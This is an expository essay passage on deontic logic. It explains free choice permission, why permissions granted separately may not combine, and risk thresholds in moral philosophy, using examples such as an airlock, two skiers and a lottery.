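Barker describes the linguist Danny Fox's derivation of free choice. A speaker who says "A or B" when she could have made a stronger statement normally suggests that she doesn't know which of the two holds. But a parent who decides what a child may eat almost certainly knows what is allowed. The hearer therefore looks for a stronger meaning and arrives at P(A) ∧ P(B) ∧ ¬P(A ∧ B), which means that the child may have an apple and may have a pear, but may not have both. This derivation leaves the logic of permission unchanged,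 so neither collapse arises.

Prohibitions provide the main evidence for this account. "You may not eat an apple or a pear" normally forbids both kinds of fruit, as SDL predicts, because ¬P(A ∨ B) is equivalent to ¬P(A) ∧ ¬P(B). If free choice were part of the meaning of "you may eat an apple or a pear", its negation should mean only that at least one of the two is forbidden.

Barker objects that speakers can normally withdraw an implicature, but someone who says "you may eat an apple or a pear" and then adds that apples are forbidden seems to contradict herself. Free choice also survives when the speaker claims no authority. Someone who predicts that John will take the pear if he "may have an apple or a pear" assumes that John has a choice, but isn't laying down what he may do. Fox's version also has the problem that it implies that having both is forbidden. A host who tells a guest to eat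 as much fruit as he likes, and adds that he may therefore have an apple or a pear, repeats herself a little but doesn't contradict herself. Michael Franke and Robert van Rooij avoid this problem with a game-theoretic method of calculating implicatures, in which the ban on having both arises only when the context makes that alternative salient.

The prediction about John is the most awkward of these for the pragmatic account. The withdrawn apple is less decisive, because a parent who grants a choice and immediately takes half back would sound contradictory on any account. Kamp also found a case where a permission granted with "or" does not give a free choice. A king tells his vassal that he may pillage one city or another, but that he must first consult the king's secretary. The vassal is not free to choose the city himself, so anyone who makes free choice part of the meaning has to explain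 why it is missing here.

### Free choice with a guard

Governatori and Rotolo keep free choice as a rule of logic but make it depend on what is forbidden. This requires two permission operators. If P(A) just means ¬O(¬A), then the condition "provided that neither A nor B is forbidden" amounts to P(A) ∧ P(B), and the guarded principle only repeats its own premise. So let Pₑ(A) mean that A has explicit permission, while P(A) remains weak permission. They propose two principles:

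- If Pₑ(A ∨ B) and O(¬A), then Pₑ(B).
- If Pₑ(A ∨ B), P(A) and P(B), then Pₑ(A) and Pₑ(B).

Explicit permission implies weak permission, assuming that somebody has settled any conflict between norms before the logic applies. If a norm permits a choice among five acts and three of them are forbidden, the reasoner removes the forbidden acts one at a time and then splits the remaining choice into two separate permissions.

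The guard is meant for cases like a dinner where etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Without the guard, a guest who is eating would have both permission to talk and a duty not to. With it, she loses the permission to talk once she starts to eat. The conflict arises only because Governatori and Rotolo write the rule as "if she is eating, she must not talk". A ban on the combination, such as the airlock's O(¬(A ∧ B)), is consistent with a separate permission for each act.

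Four of their six systems lack inheritance, but all six keep replacement of equivalents, which has a consequence for pairs of acts. Suppose the airlock manual explicitly permits opening the inner door, and no rule forbids having it open, whether the outer door is open or shut.

1. Pₑ(A), a premise.
2. P(A ∧ B) and P(A ∧ ¬B), because no rule forbids either.
3. Pₑ((A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B)), from line 1 by replacement.
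4. Pₑ(A ∧ B) and Pₑ(A ∧ ¬B), from lines 2 and 3 by the second guarded principle.

The crew thus have explicit permission to have both doors open, although the manual mentions only one. If the usual airlock rule forbids A ∧ B, the first guarded principle instead gives Pₑ(A ∧ ¬B), permission to open the inner door with the outer one shut. The guard also works for prohibitions on three acts. If Ana may go on a spacewalk and somebody must stay in the cabin, she has explicit permission to go out with Ben. In the logic, it follows that the two of them may go out with Cleo inside.

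The guarded principles therefore never permit a forbidden combination. But if no rule addresses a combination that includes an explicitly permitted act, the principles make the combination explicitly permitted too, provided that the act is also allowed without the rest of the combination. Governatori and Rotolo state that their systems do not in general lead from "you may eat an apple or a pear" to "you may eat an apple and a pear". The inference does fail where a rule forbids eating both, but it holds if no rule forbids eating both or eating just one. Static permission, which adds explicit permissions to the code one at a time, would not give this result. The difference matters if explicit permissions have special force. On Bulygin's principle that a lower authority cannot prohibit what a higher one has permitted, the crew's captain could no longer ban having both doors open, even though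 nobody had considered that case.

Governatori and Rotolo notice a related effect, which they call a controlled permission explosion. If a norm explicitly permits a logical truth, as in "you may work or not work", then everything weakly permitted becomes explicitly permitted. They suggest an axiom that no logical truth is explicitly permitted. This axiom would not affect the derivation for the two doors, which starts from an ordinary permission. In the two systems with inheritance, any explicit permission causes the same explosion. From Pₑ(A), inheritance gives Pₑ(A ∨ B), and if B is weakly permitted, the second guarded principle gives Pₑ(B).

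Default logic, a formalism for conclusions that stand unless something blocks them, offers another way to state a guard. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give each norm its own list of constraints that determine when it may be used. One of their examples for guarded free choice combines a diner's permission to work, relax or not pay the bill with a duty to pay it. Free choice without a guard would permit the diner not to pay. Under Governatori and Rotolo's principles, the duty removes that option, and working and relaxing each become permitted if no other rule forbids them.

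Piazza and Sabatini also let separate permissions combine. In their system, an extension is roughly a largest set of norms that someone can apply together without violating the norms' constraints, along with everything that follows from that set. Something is permitted if it belongs to at least one extension. If the manual permits opening each door and contains no other norm, a single extension contains both permissions, so having both doors open is permitted. An unconditional rule against having both open would put the two permissions in different extensions. Permissions therefore agglomerate unless a norm prevents it, which is convenient but risky if the drafters have overlooked a dangerous combination.

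### Two kinds of "and"

According to Barker, the puzzle arises because classical logic does not represent how much permission a speaker has granted. He follows Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who proposed using linear logic in an unpublished 1997 paper. In classical logic, a reasoner can use an assumption any number of times or not at all. In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, she must use each assumption exactly once.

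Because of this, "and" divides into two connectives. A ⊗ B means both A and B, each from its own share of the resources. A & B means the recipient can choose either one, but not both. Suppose a cook has enough sugar and eggs for a meringue or an angel food cake, but not both. She can offer her guest "meringue & cake", but not "meringue ⊗ cake". There is also A ⊕ B, which means one or the other, where somebody else decides which.

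Permission then takes the form of an implication. Let δ mean that all things are as required, and let A ⊸ δ, the linear version of "if A then δ", mean that A has explicit permission. "You may eat an apple or a pear" becomes (A ⊕ B) ⊸ δ, and free choice follows in a few steps:

1. From A we can infer A ⊕ B, and with the permission this gives δ. So the permission yields A ⊸ δ.
2. From B we can infer A ⊕ B in the same way, so the permission yields B ⊸ δ.
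3. The same single permission supports either conclusion, so it yields (A ⊸ δ) & (B ⊸ δ).

The "&" in line 3 makes the permission a choice. To get (A ⊸ δ) ⊗ (B ⊸ δ), we would have to use the permission twice. If a child eats both pieces of fruit on one permission, we get δ plus an unused assumption that she ate the second piece, which we cannot discard in this logic. In Barker's example, someone who may eat an apple eats one and kills the postman at the same time. The permission does not show that all is well, because the killing is still among the assumptions.

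Neither collapse arises. To infer (A ⊕ B) ⊸ δ from A ⊸ δ, we would also need B ⊸ δ, and we have no permission for B. The derivation by replacement fails because A alone does not yield "A and B, or A and not B" when "and" means ⊗. A permission for one act therefore leaves its combinations with other acts undecided, as Barker intends.

Prohibition is harder for this account to explain. Its translation of "you may not eat an apple or a pear" implies only that one of the two is forbidden, so Barker explains the stronger reading as an implicature. If only apples were forbidden, a cooperative speaker would have said so, so the hearer infers that both are. But "if John may not have an apple or a pear, he'll go hungry" seems to suppose that John may have neither, and here too the speaker claims no authority over what John may eat. Barker's test against Fox therefore also counts against his own treatment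 of prohibition.

Barker wants "you may eat an apple and you may also eat a pear" to be able to permit eating two pieces of fruit. Joining the permissions with ⊗ explains this reading, because eating the apple uses up one permission and eating the pear uses up the other. But the airlock manual also contains two separate permissions, and using both at once would empty the cabin of air. Counting permissions shows how many acts they cover, but not whether the acts are safe together. To get the airlock right, we must join its permissions with & instead of ⊗, which requires already knowing that there is no joint permission.

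### Exact ways of making a sentence true

Truthmaker semantics, which the philosopher Kit Fine has developed, does not allow every replacement of equivalents, but it still allows many. It uses states, which are parts of a world, such as the inner door being open. A state exactly verifies a sentence when it makes the sentence true and contains nothing irrelevant to it. The state of both doors being open makes "the inner door is open" true but does not exactly verify it, because the outer door is irrelevant.

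A state exactly verifies A ∨ B if it exactly verifies A or exactly verifies B. It exactly verifies A ∧ B if it consists of a state that exactly verifies A and one that exactly verifies B. P(A) then means that every state that exactly verifies A is acceptable. Suppose that each door's being open is an acceptable state, but that both being open is not:

| Sentence | States that exactly verify it | Permitted? |
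|---|---|---|
| A | inner open | yes |
| B | outer open | yes |
| A ∨ B | inner open; outer open | yes |
| A ∧ B | both open | no |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B) | both open; inner open and outer shut | no |

Free choice holds because every state that exactly verifies A also exactly verifies A ∨ B. Inheritance fails because an open inner door might be acceptable when an open outer door is not. The collapse by replacement fails because the sentence in the last row, though classically equivalent to A, has different verifiers. On this account, unlike on open permission, the crew can be permitted to open the inner door without being permitted to do so in every circumstance.

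Governatori and Rotolo argue against giving up replacement because O(A) might then be compatible with permission to do ¬A, which is defined as ¬O(¬¬A). Truthmaker semantics avoids this objection, since in its standard form ¬¬A has the same exact verifiers as A. Many of the equivalences it does reject add or drop subject matter. A person who simplifies a rulebook by ordinary logic could therefore change what it permits. For example, most readers would probably agree that "you may open the inner door, whether the outer one is open or shut" grants more than "you may open the inner door".

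Some versions of the semantics also count a state that verifies A and B together as an exact verifier of A ∨ B. In those versions, "you may eat an apple or a pear" would also permit eating both, so anyone who agrees with Barker that it does not has to use the narrower clause. More generally, somebody must specify which states are acceptable, and the acceptability of two states does not determine whether their combination is acceptable. The semantics therefore allows two acts to be permitted separately but not together, but it does not identify the cases where this happens. A crew that relies on P(A) must still check what else is the case before opening the door.

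The linguist Maria Aloni reached a similar result in 2007 without using states. In her account, "or" introduces a set of alternatives, and "may" applies to each of them. "You may eat an apple or a pear" is therefore true only if you may eat an apple and you may eat a pear, where each "may" has its ordinary meaning.

### Which worlds a new permission opens

Lewis (1975), in *A problem about permission*, asks what changes when somebody grants a permission, rather than what follows from one already in force. He describes a game in which a Master gives orders and permissions to a Slave. At any time, the sphere of permissibility is the set of worlds that the Slave may bring about. A command is true if what it commands happens in every still-possible world in the sphere, and a permission is true if what it permits happens in at least one, as with O and P in SDL. When the Master gives a command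 or permission that would otherwise be false, the sphere changes to make it true.

The Master's order to carry rocks removes from the sphere the worlds where the Slave doesn't carry them, and no others. A permission can't work the opposite way, by adding every world where the permitted thing happens. Suppose that the Slave must carry rocks every day and must never drink the Master's wine, and on Thursday the Master tells him that he need not work tomorrow. Adding every world where he does no work on Friday would also permit him to take Saturday off and to drink the wine on his day off, neither of which the Master has permitted.

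This proposal makes each new permission an open one. At the other extreme, adding a single world would be enough to make the Master's words true, but the Slave surely has more than one way to spend his holiday. A permission adds more than one world but fewer than this proposal does, and Lewis considers several ways to pick them out.

One idea is to add the worlds most similar to those that were permissible before. But the holiday most similar to a day of carrying rocks might be a day of lifting weights in a gymnasium, and the Slave is not confined to that. Another is to add the worlds that were least objectionable before, since a Friday off is a smaller offence than a Friday off with wine. Lewis thinks this may be right, but it requires a ranking of impermissible worlds, and he sees no rule for how each new command should change the ranking. He also considers relying on the Master's purposes,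 but a Slave who knew them fully would need no orders, and one who didn't know them could not work out what a permission covers. The Slave might know just enough to interpret permissions while still needing orders, but Lewis doubts that the game works only in that case.

Another method represents the sphere by a list of requirements and strikes out those that conflict with the permission. If the list has a separate entry for each day's work, the permission removes only the entry for Friday. But a list with just two entries, one requiring work every morning of the week and the other requiring work every afternoon, represents the same sphere. Both entries conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees Saturday as well. The result depends on how we write the list, much as van Fraassen's method for duties depends on what counts as one norm.

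The airlock raises a version of the same problem when one permission follows another. Suppose the crew must at first keep both doors shut, and the list contains one requirement for each door. The captain permits them to open the inner door, which removes the first requirement, and later permits them to open the outer door, which removes the second. No requirement remains, so they may have both doors open. If the list had also contained "never have both doors open", that rule would have survived, because neither permission alone conflicts with it. Yet adding it to the original list would not have changed which worlds were permissible, since it follows from the requirement about either door. On this method, whether two successive permissions agglomerate can depend on whether the original list contained a rule that was redundant at the time.

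Lewis doubts that any principle could be both precise and clearly correct. In an example he takes from Thomas Cornides, a child is told that she may play only if she does her homework, and that she may watch television only if she plays. Then she gets permission to watch television without doing her homework. This permission conflicts with the two earlier rules together but with neither of them alone. If the first rule gives way, she may watch television without homework as long as she plays. If the second gives way, she need not play. Lewis thinks that even if we knew everything relevant about the family and its reasons for having rules, it might remain unclear whether she may skip both homework and play.

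## Acts within a risk threshold singly and beyond it together

A rule such as "never have both doors open" specifies the combination it forbids. A limit on risk also forbids combinations, but without specifying them, since whether two acts together exceed the limit depends on how their risks add up.

### Adding up small risks

Suppose that the crew may do anything whose chance of causing a leak is at most 0.001, and that each use of the airlock has a 0.0004 chance of causing one, independently of other uses. The chance of at least one leak in n uses is then 1 − 0.9996ⁿ.

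| Uses of the airlock | Chance of a leak | Within the limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | yes |
| 2 | 0.00079984 | yes |
| 3 | 0.00119952 | no |

If a course of action is acceptable whenever its total risk is within the limit, then, as with the three spacewalkers, the crew may use the airlock twice but not three times.

The total risk also depends on how the separate risks are related. If every leak would come from the same hidden crack, which is either there or not, three uses are as risky as one, and the crew may make all three. If no two uses could both cause a leak, the risks add up to 0.0012. The total cannot exceed this sum as long as the risk of each use stays the same whatever else the crew do. Under that condition, acts whose separate risks sum to no more than the limit can be combined without exceeding it, even if nobody knows how the risks are related.

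All this assumes that the limit applies to the whole course of action. A flight controller who compares each use separately with the limit will approve every one. After a hundred uses, the chance of at least one leak is about 3.9%, almost forty times the limit.

### The two skiers

Moral philosophers have met the same difficulty in absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of action whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a theory should apply when someone isn't sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers. If any chance that the act is of that kind makes it wrong, nearly everything is wrong, since almost any act might break some forgotten promise. If only certainty makes it wrong, the prohibition almost never applies.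 The third answer is that the act is wrong when the chance exceeds some threshold.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* restates Jackson and Smith's example against thresholds. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. On her moral theory, she ought to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but must never kill an innocent person, even one who is a threat. She doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose, for illustration, that each skier has an independent 96% chance of being a deliberate attacker, and that she must be at least 95% sure before she shoots.

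| Act | Chance that everyone she shoots is an attacker | At least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the first skier | 0.96 | yes |
| Shoot the second skier | 0.96 | yes |
| Shoot both | 0.9216 | no |

Let S₁ and S₂ stand for shooting the first skier and shooting the second. She then has the duties O(S₁), O(S₂) and O(¬(S₁ ∧ S₂)). By agglomeration, the first two give O(S₁ ∧ S₂), which conflicts with the third. Even without agglomeration, she can't fulfil all three duties, though she can fulfil any two, as with the three prohibitions in *Sophie's Choice*. Jackson and Smith therefore reject the threshold view, and since they find the alternatives no better, they conclude that uncertainty is a fatal problem for absolutist theories.

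A defender of thresholds might reply that separate permissions often fail to combine. Huemer agrees, and gives the example of a bomb that Susan can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but which explodes if she cuts both. His objection to thresholds rests on a more careful principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The bomb is not a counterexample, because Susan may not cut the red wire if she cuts the blue one. The skiers' case is different, because shooting the first skier doesn't change what the second knows or whom he threatens.

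The acceptable-worlds reading supports Huemer's principle. If B is permitted, some acceptable world contains it. If A is still permitted given B, some acceptable world contains both. A defender of thresholds must therefore either deny that the second shot is still permitted after the first or allow both.

### A limit on everything one does

Patrick Hawley, as Huemer interprets him, denies that the second shot is still permitted. On this view, the threshold applies to sequences of acts as well as to single acts, so the bystander may shoot either skier but not both. She then has the same kind of permission as the airlock crew.

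Huemer objects that the approach breaks down over many acts. Suppose that courts may not run more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and that they convict only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. This standard seems extremely cautious, but after 1,026 convictions the chance that at least one convict is innocent exceeds 5%. The approach would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system for a large society.

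Counting only what each agent does leads to other odd results. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be 99% sure in its next case, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure. Tarsney makes the same complaint about a lifetime "moral risk budget", under which one person could not take a risk that another may take, merely because she has already taken more risk.

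These objections are stronger against a lifetime limit on moral risk than against limits in general. Engineers can sensibly set a limit for a single flight, because any leak during it endangers the same cabin and crew. It is much less clear why an unrelated trial should make a defendant harder to convict.

### Risks to one person at a time

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, instead allow both shots. They argue that the threshold view avoids the dilemma if the prohibition depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being killed though innocent, and shooting the other skier doesn't raise it. If neither has a sufficient objection to being shot, nobody has a sufficient objection to shooting both. The 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent isn't a risk to any particular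 person.

Agglomeration still fails when two acts threaten the same person. Two independent 4% risks of wronging one person give a 7.84% chance of wronging him, so a limit between those figures permits each act but not both. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer and less troubling. His main objection concerns risks spread over many people. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war, saving many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The person-by-person rule forbids the shooting because the man's risk is above 10%. But nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10%, so the rule allows the bombing if the benefits are large enough.

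Lowering the limit doesn't help, since Huemer can add more cities. Someone who accepts the person-by-person rule could add a separate limit on the number of victims, but then the skiers' joint risk might matter again.

### One bullet or two

Tarsney defends a different way of allowing both shots, which he calls Minimalism. The chances involved in each simple choice determine whether that choice is permitted. A combination of choices has no prospects of its own to compare with the threshold, so any status it has comes from its parts by the laws of deontic logic. Shooting both skiers is then permitted or required because each shot is. Minimalism therefore assumes that the combined risk is irrelevant, so it provides no test of agglomeration against that risk.

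Jackson and Smith also imagine that the bystander can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that she is still making two choices, because she could have shot either skier alone. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she makes only one choice, and its 7.84% risk is above the threshold. So on his view, she may kill both skiers with one bullet only if she could also have killed each separately. He admits that this is very counterintuitive. The person-by-person rule avoids this result, because the risk to each skier is the same however many bullets she uses.

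Tarsney thinks that absolutists can't avoid some implausible conclusion of this kind. His argument begins with an agent who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If she may do this, it seems that a thousand agents may each do it, and that one agent may do it a thousand times. It then seems that she may press a thousand such buttons at once, or press a single master button that triggers them all, or press the master button when there are no others. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%, and the expected number of innocent dead is ten. This is close to killing exactly ten innocent people for certain in order to save ten thousand, which absolutists forbid. Tarsney finds it least implausible to stop at the master button with no others, where a thousand choices become one.

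### Ranking whole courses of action

Huemer's own solution is to deny that any reason has infinite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Any theory that ranks whole courses of action in a single order, as this one does, satisfies Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. The four courses are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. If A is appropriate whether or not one does B, doing both is at least as good as B alone, and A alone is at least as good as neither. If B is appropriate whether or not one does A, doing both is at least as good as A alone, and therefore at least as good as neither. So doing both is at least as good as every alternative.

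In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) calls the difficulty about combined acts the Agglomeration Problem and argues that absolutists can solve it without giving up their commitments. He recommends that most of them adopt a version of the rule to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. The usual axioms behind this rule include Continuity, which in effect means that any good outcome is worth some risk. He allows absolutists to drop Continuity where they refuse certain trade-offs, and to drop the axiom that any two options are comparable.

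Another way to combine priorities with expected value is to cap the total value of lesser benefits. Suppose each of three risky acts has a 0.0004 chance of killing someone. As a fraction of the value of a life, the benefit of one act is worth 0.0006, a second act adds 0.0005, a third adds 0.0003, and no number of further acts could bring the total above 0.0015. Any two of the acts are worth their risk, but the third isn't, since it adds a risk of 0.0004 and a benefit of only 0.0003. The pattern is the same as for the airlock, but it doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because each act is appropriate only if one doesn't do both of the others. The drawback is that when the benefits go to different people, the third person's benefit counts for less just because two strangers have already received theirs.

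### Many headaches and one life

Risks that fall on different people also raise a problem for common moral views that don't mention thresholds. Most people think that you should save one life rather than cure any number of headaches, a principle that Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, calls Many-Few. They also think that you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death for a small benefit to that person, as when you drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway. Dougherty calls this Risk Tolerance, and he argues that the two principles are inconsistent.

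In his example, someone has swallowed a poison that will cause a headache and then death. The reliable antidote is certain to save the victim's life but won't cure the headache. The chancy antidote will probably do both, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. In a slightly shortened form, his Repetition Argument runs:

1. You may bring the chancy antidote to one victim, by Risk Tolerance.
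2. If you may bring it to one victim, you may bring it to any sequence of victims.
3. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one victim in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. So you may make this outcome nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is wrong to make that outcome nearly certain.
6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life, which contradicts Many-Few.

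The sequence has to include more than a billion people. With a billion, the chance that at least one dies is about 63%, and with five billion it is more than 99%.

Alastair Norcross had used similar cases in 1998 to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death, but he relied on a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, which many opponents of consequentialism reject. Dougherty relies only on claims about what is permitted. He doesn't say which of the two principles we should give up.

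Line 2 lets permissions accumulate. Derek Parfit held that we shouldn't ignore a very small chance when we will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty replies with the example of someone who leaves home and wonders whether the gas is on. Whether she should go back today depends on today's risk and today's inconvenience, not on what she did last week. He argues that if the total convenience of never going back isn't worth the total risk, then going on isn't worth the risk on any single day. He draws a principle from such cases, called Only Effects Matter: when a risky act affects only one person, whether it is permissible depends only on its possible or actual effects for that person.

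Dougherty accepts that permissions don't combine when one act makes another riskier. A small lifeboat has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and each further child doubles the chance. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not. The antidotes differ because each victim's risk stays at one in a billion, however many other victims there are.

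However, the gas example doesn't fully support line 2. It shows that total risk matters no more than the separate risks when costs and benefits add up, as one person's inconveniences do. Defenders of Many-Few deny that headaches add up this way, so they can hold that each risk is worth taking but the total risk isn't.

Dougherty also considers whether an act might be justified when it is in everyone's interest beforehand, given the chances each person faces. The antidotes would pass this test, and leaving an identified person to die would fail it. But suppose that a billion people have taken the poison, and you can make either a billion vials of a drug that only saves lives or one fewer vial of a drug that also cures headaches. A roulette wheel will distribute the vials at random. Making the better drug is in everyone's interest beforehand, but one person will certainly die, and Dougherty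 finds this unacceptable. The case raises the same problem for the person-by-person rule as Huemer's ten cities.

He finds no satisfactory solution. If we give up Many-Few, we lose a major objection to utilitarianism, and if we give up Risk Tolerance, we are no longer permitted to offer people lifts or serve them raw fish. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar argues that we can keep both sets of judgements by considering people's prospects before the risk is taken as well as the outcomes afterwards.

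### Each and all together

Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that line 2 is ambiguous. Let A₁ to Aₙ stand for bringing the chancy antidote to each of n victims. Given that any one of these acts is permitted, line 2 could mean either of two things:

- Narrow reading: P(A₁) ∧ P(A₂) ∧ … ∧ P(Aₙ). Each act is permitted.
- Wide reading: P(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ). Doing all of them is permitted.

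Risk Tolerance supports the narrow reading, that each act is permissible, since the victims are all in the same position. But line 4 requires the wide reading, that doing all the acts together is permissible, because a death is nearly certain only if all of them are done. Inferring the wide reading from the narrow one requires agglomeration for permission, which fails even in standard deontic logic (SDL).

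To explain why agglomeration fails here, Kirkpatrick proposes a constraint on the risks a person may impose. If firing a gun at one person has a one-in-four chance of seriously harming him, firing at two people raises the chance of seriously harming someone to 7 in 16. A reviewer suggested a more general explanation, that several permissible acts may together make up an impermissible one. For example, doing either of two harmless things may be fine when doing both would break a promise. Kirkpatrick agrees, but prefers his own constraint for risks because it explains why the combination is wrong.

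Kirkpatrick also answers the objection that Only Effects Matter already establishes line 2. Dougherty states the principle only for acts that affect one person, so it can show that each delivery of the antidote is permitted, but not that delivering it to everyone is. Kirkpatrick also considers a version generalised to groups. If we extend the principle in the natural way, the permissibility of the whole series depends on its effects on everyone, which include a nearly certain death.

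Because of the ambiguity, the Repetition Argument is invalid as it stands, but Dougherty could restate it with Huemer's principle. On his view of independent risks, you may give the antidote to each victim whether or not you give it to the others. If so, it should be appropriate to give it to them all. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must say either that giving the antidote eventually stops being permitted because of what earlier victims received, or that the whole series is wrong although each step was permitted.

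### Believing that every ticket will lose

Beliefs raise a similar question. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so one seems justified in believing of each that it will lose. But one isn't justified in believing that all of them will lose. Thomas Kroedel proposes to solve this by treating justification as a kind of permission. He defends this solution in *Why Epistemic Permissions Don't Agglomerate* with two principles, High, on which one may believe whatever is sufficiently probable on one's evidence, and Low, on which one may not believe what is sufficiently improbable.

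Let t₁ to t₁₀₀₀ say of each ticket that it will lose, and let Bel mean "one believes that".

1. P(Bel(t₁)), P(Bel(t₂)) and so on for every ticket, by High.
2. ¬P(Bel(t₁ ∧ t₂ ∧ … ∧ t₁₀₀₀)), by Low, since one ticket is certain to win.
3. If P(Bel(t₁) ∧ … ∧ Bel(t₁₀₀₀)), then P(Bel(t₁ ∧ … ∧ t₁₀₀₀)). Someone who may hold several beliefs together may believe their conjunction.
4. ¬P(Bel(t₁) ∧ … ∧ Bel(t₁₀₀₀)), from lines 2 and 3.

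Lines 1 and 4 together are a failure of agglomeration.

Clayton Littlejohn accepts that permissions to act don't agglomerate but asks why the same should hold for permissions to believe. He thinks Kroedel needs the further principle that one can't justifiably add a belief if doing so would make it too likely that one's beliefs include an error. Littlejohn finds the consequences of this principle implausible. The principle resembles Hawley's limit on sequences, since each belief would use up part of an allowance. Kroedel replies that the derivation never uses it. Line 4 is equivalent to a duty not to hold all thousand beliefs. If someone already holds 999 of them, it doesn't follow that she has a duty not to form the last one, because she could also comply by dropping one of the others. Deriving that duty would require factual detachment, the rule that O(A → B) and A together imply O(B), and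 Littlejohn doesn't accept this rule either.

Kroedel's reply is formally correct, but it leaves the last permission much weaker than it sounds. Someone who believes that each of the other tickets will lose may believe the same of the last one, but she can't add that belief and keep the others without violating her duty. The surgeon is in a similar position when she may incise but hasn't given the anaesthetic.

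Littlejohn also objects to line 1. However many tickets there are, a reflective person knows she is in no position to know that hers will lose, and Littlejohn holds that believing it anyway would be deeply irrational. Kroedel answers that High is at least as plausible as Littlejohn's principle, so one can just as well use High to reject that principle. If Littlejohn is right, the lottery isn't a case of non-agglomeration, because the separate beliefs aren't permitted. Boylan's office example might still be one, since people who believe that Alice is at work today need not think that they are in no position to know it.

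## Acts performed together and acts performed in sequence

The airlock crew may open the inner door, shut it and then open the outer door, but they may not skip the middle step. A formula such as P(A ∧ B) can't express this difference. In SDL the operators apply to propositions, here "the inner door is open" and "the outer door is open". A ∧ B is equivalent to B ∧ A, so it doesn't record which door the crew opened first. It also doesn't record whether they shut that door before opening the other. Even with times added to the propositions, SDL would not describe how an act at one moment changes what is true at the next.

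Other systems apply the operators to acts. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "ought-to-be" systems, of which SDL is the best known, from "ought-to-do" systems. Von Wright's first logic was an ought-to-do system. Krister Segerberg returned to acts in *A Deontic Logic of Action* (1982), and a family of later logics developed from his.

### An algebra of acts

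Let a be the act of opening the inner door and b the act of opening the outer door, while A and B still mean that the doors are open. Segerberg builds complex acts from simple ones. In the notation of Areces and colleagues, a ⊓ b is doing both together and a ⊔ b is doing at least one of them. Let ¬a stand for not doing a, and 0 for the impossible act. These operations obey the laws of Boolean algebra, as do "and", "or" and "not" in propositional logic.

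Each act corresponds to the set of outcomes it can have. Some outcomes are legal, some are illegal, and none is both. F(a) ("a is forbidden") means that every outcome of a is illegal. Segerberg's permission, Perm(a), means that every outcome of a is legal, so it is a form of open permission.

Suppose that both doors are shut and that the crew can open either, both or neither in a single step. Two acts then give four complete combinations:

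| Combination | What the crew do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| a ⊓ ¬b | open the inner door only | legal |
| ¬a ⊓ b | open the outer door only | legal |
| ¬a ⊓ ¬b | open neither | legal |
| a ⊓ b | open both | illegal |

Prohibition passes from an act to every combination that contains it. This follows from Segerberg's axiom that a choice is forbidden exactly when each option is, F(a ⊔ b) ↔ (F(a) ∧ F(b)):

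1. F(a), a premise.
2. a = a ⊔ (a ⊓ b), because doing a, or doing a together with b, is simply doing a.
3. F(a ⊔ (a ⊓ b)), from lines 1 and 2.
4. F(a ⊓ b), from line 3 by the axiom.

As we would expect, if smoking in the cabin is forbidden, so is smoking in the cabin while reading. The result holds because F(a) covers every way of doing a, so an act that would be acceptable when combined with some other act is not forbidden in this sense. Areces and colleagues give the example of drinking while driving, which is forbidden although neither drinking nor driving need be.

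Segerberg has a matching axiom for permission, Perm(a ⊔ b) ↔ (Perm(a) ∧ Perm(b)), so Perm(a) implies Perm(a ⊓ b), as with any open permission. Suppose that a is permitted and another act c is forbidden. Then a ⊓ c is permitted because it contains a, and forbidden because it contains c. By another axiom, only the impossible act is both permitted and forbidden, so a ⊓ c must be impossible. For example, if opening a door is permitted in this sense, it is impossible to do anything forbidden while opening it.

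In *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer discusses the same difficulty for a similar operator. If someone has this kind of permission to fire a gun, she also has permission to fire it while aiming at the president. Meyer, Frank Dignum and Roel Wieringa proposed attaching a context to each permission, the set of acts under consideration. If the context leaves out aiming at the president, the permission covers every remaining way of firing the gun. This gives the right answer, but whoever writes the permission must anticipate and exclude the dangerous combinations.

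In the airlock, the act a has one legal and one illegal outcome, so it is neither forbidden nor permitted in Segerberg's sense. He also defines a second operator for weak permission, which means "not forbidden".

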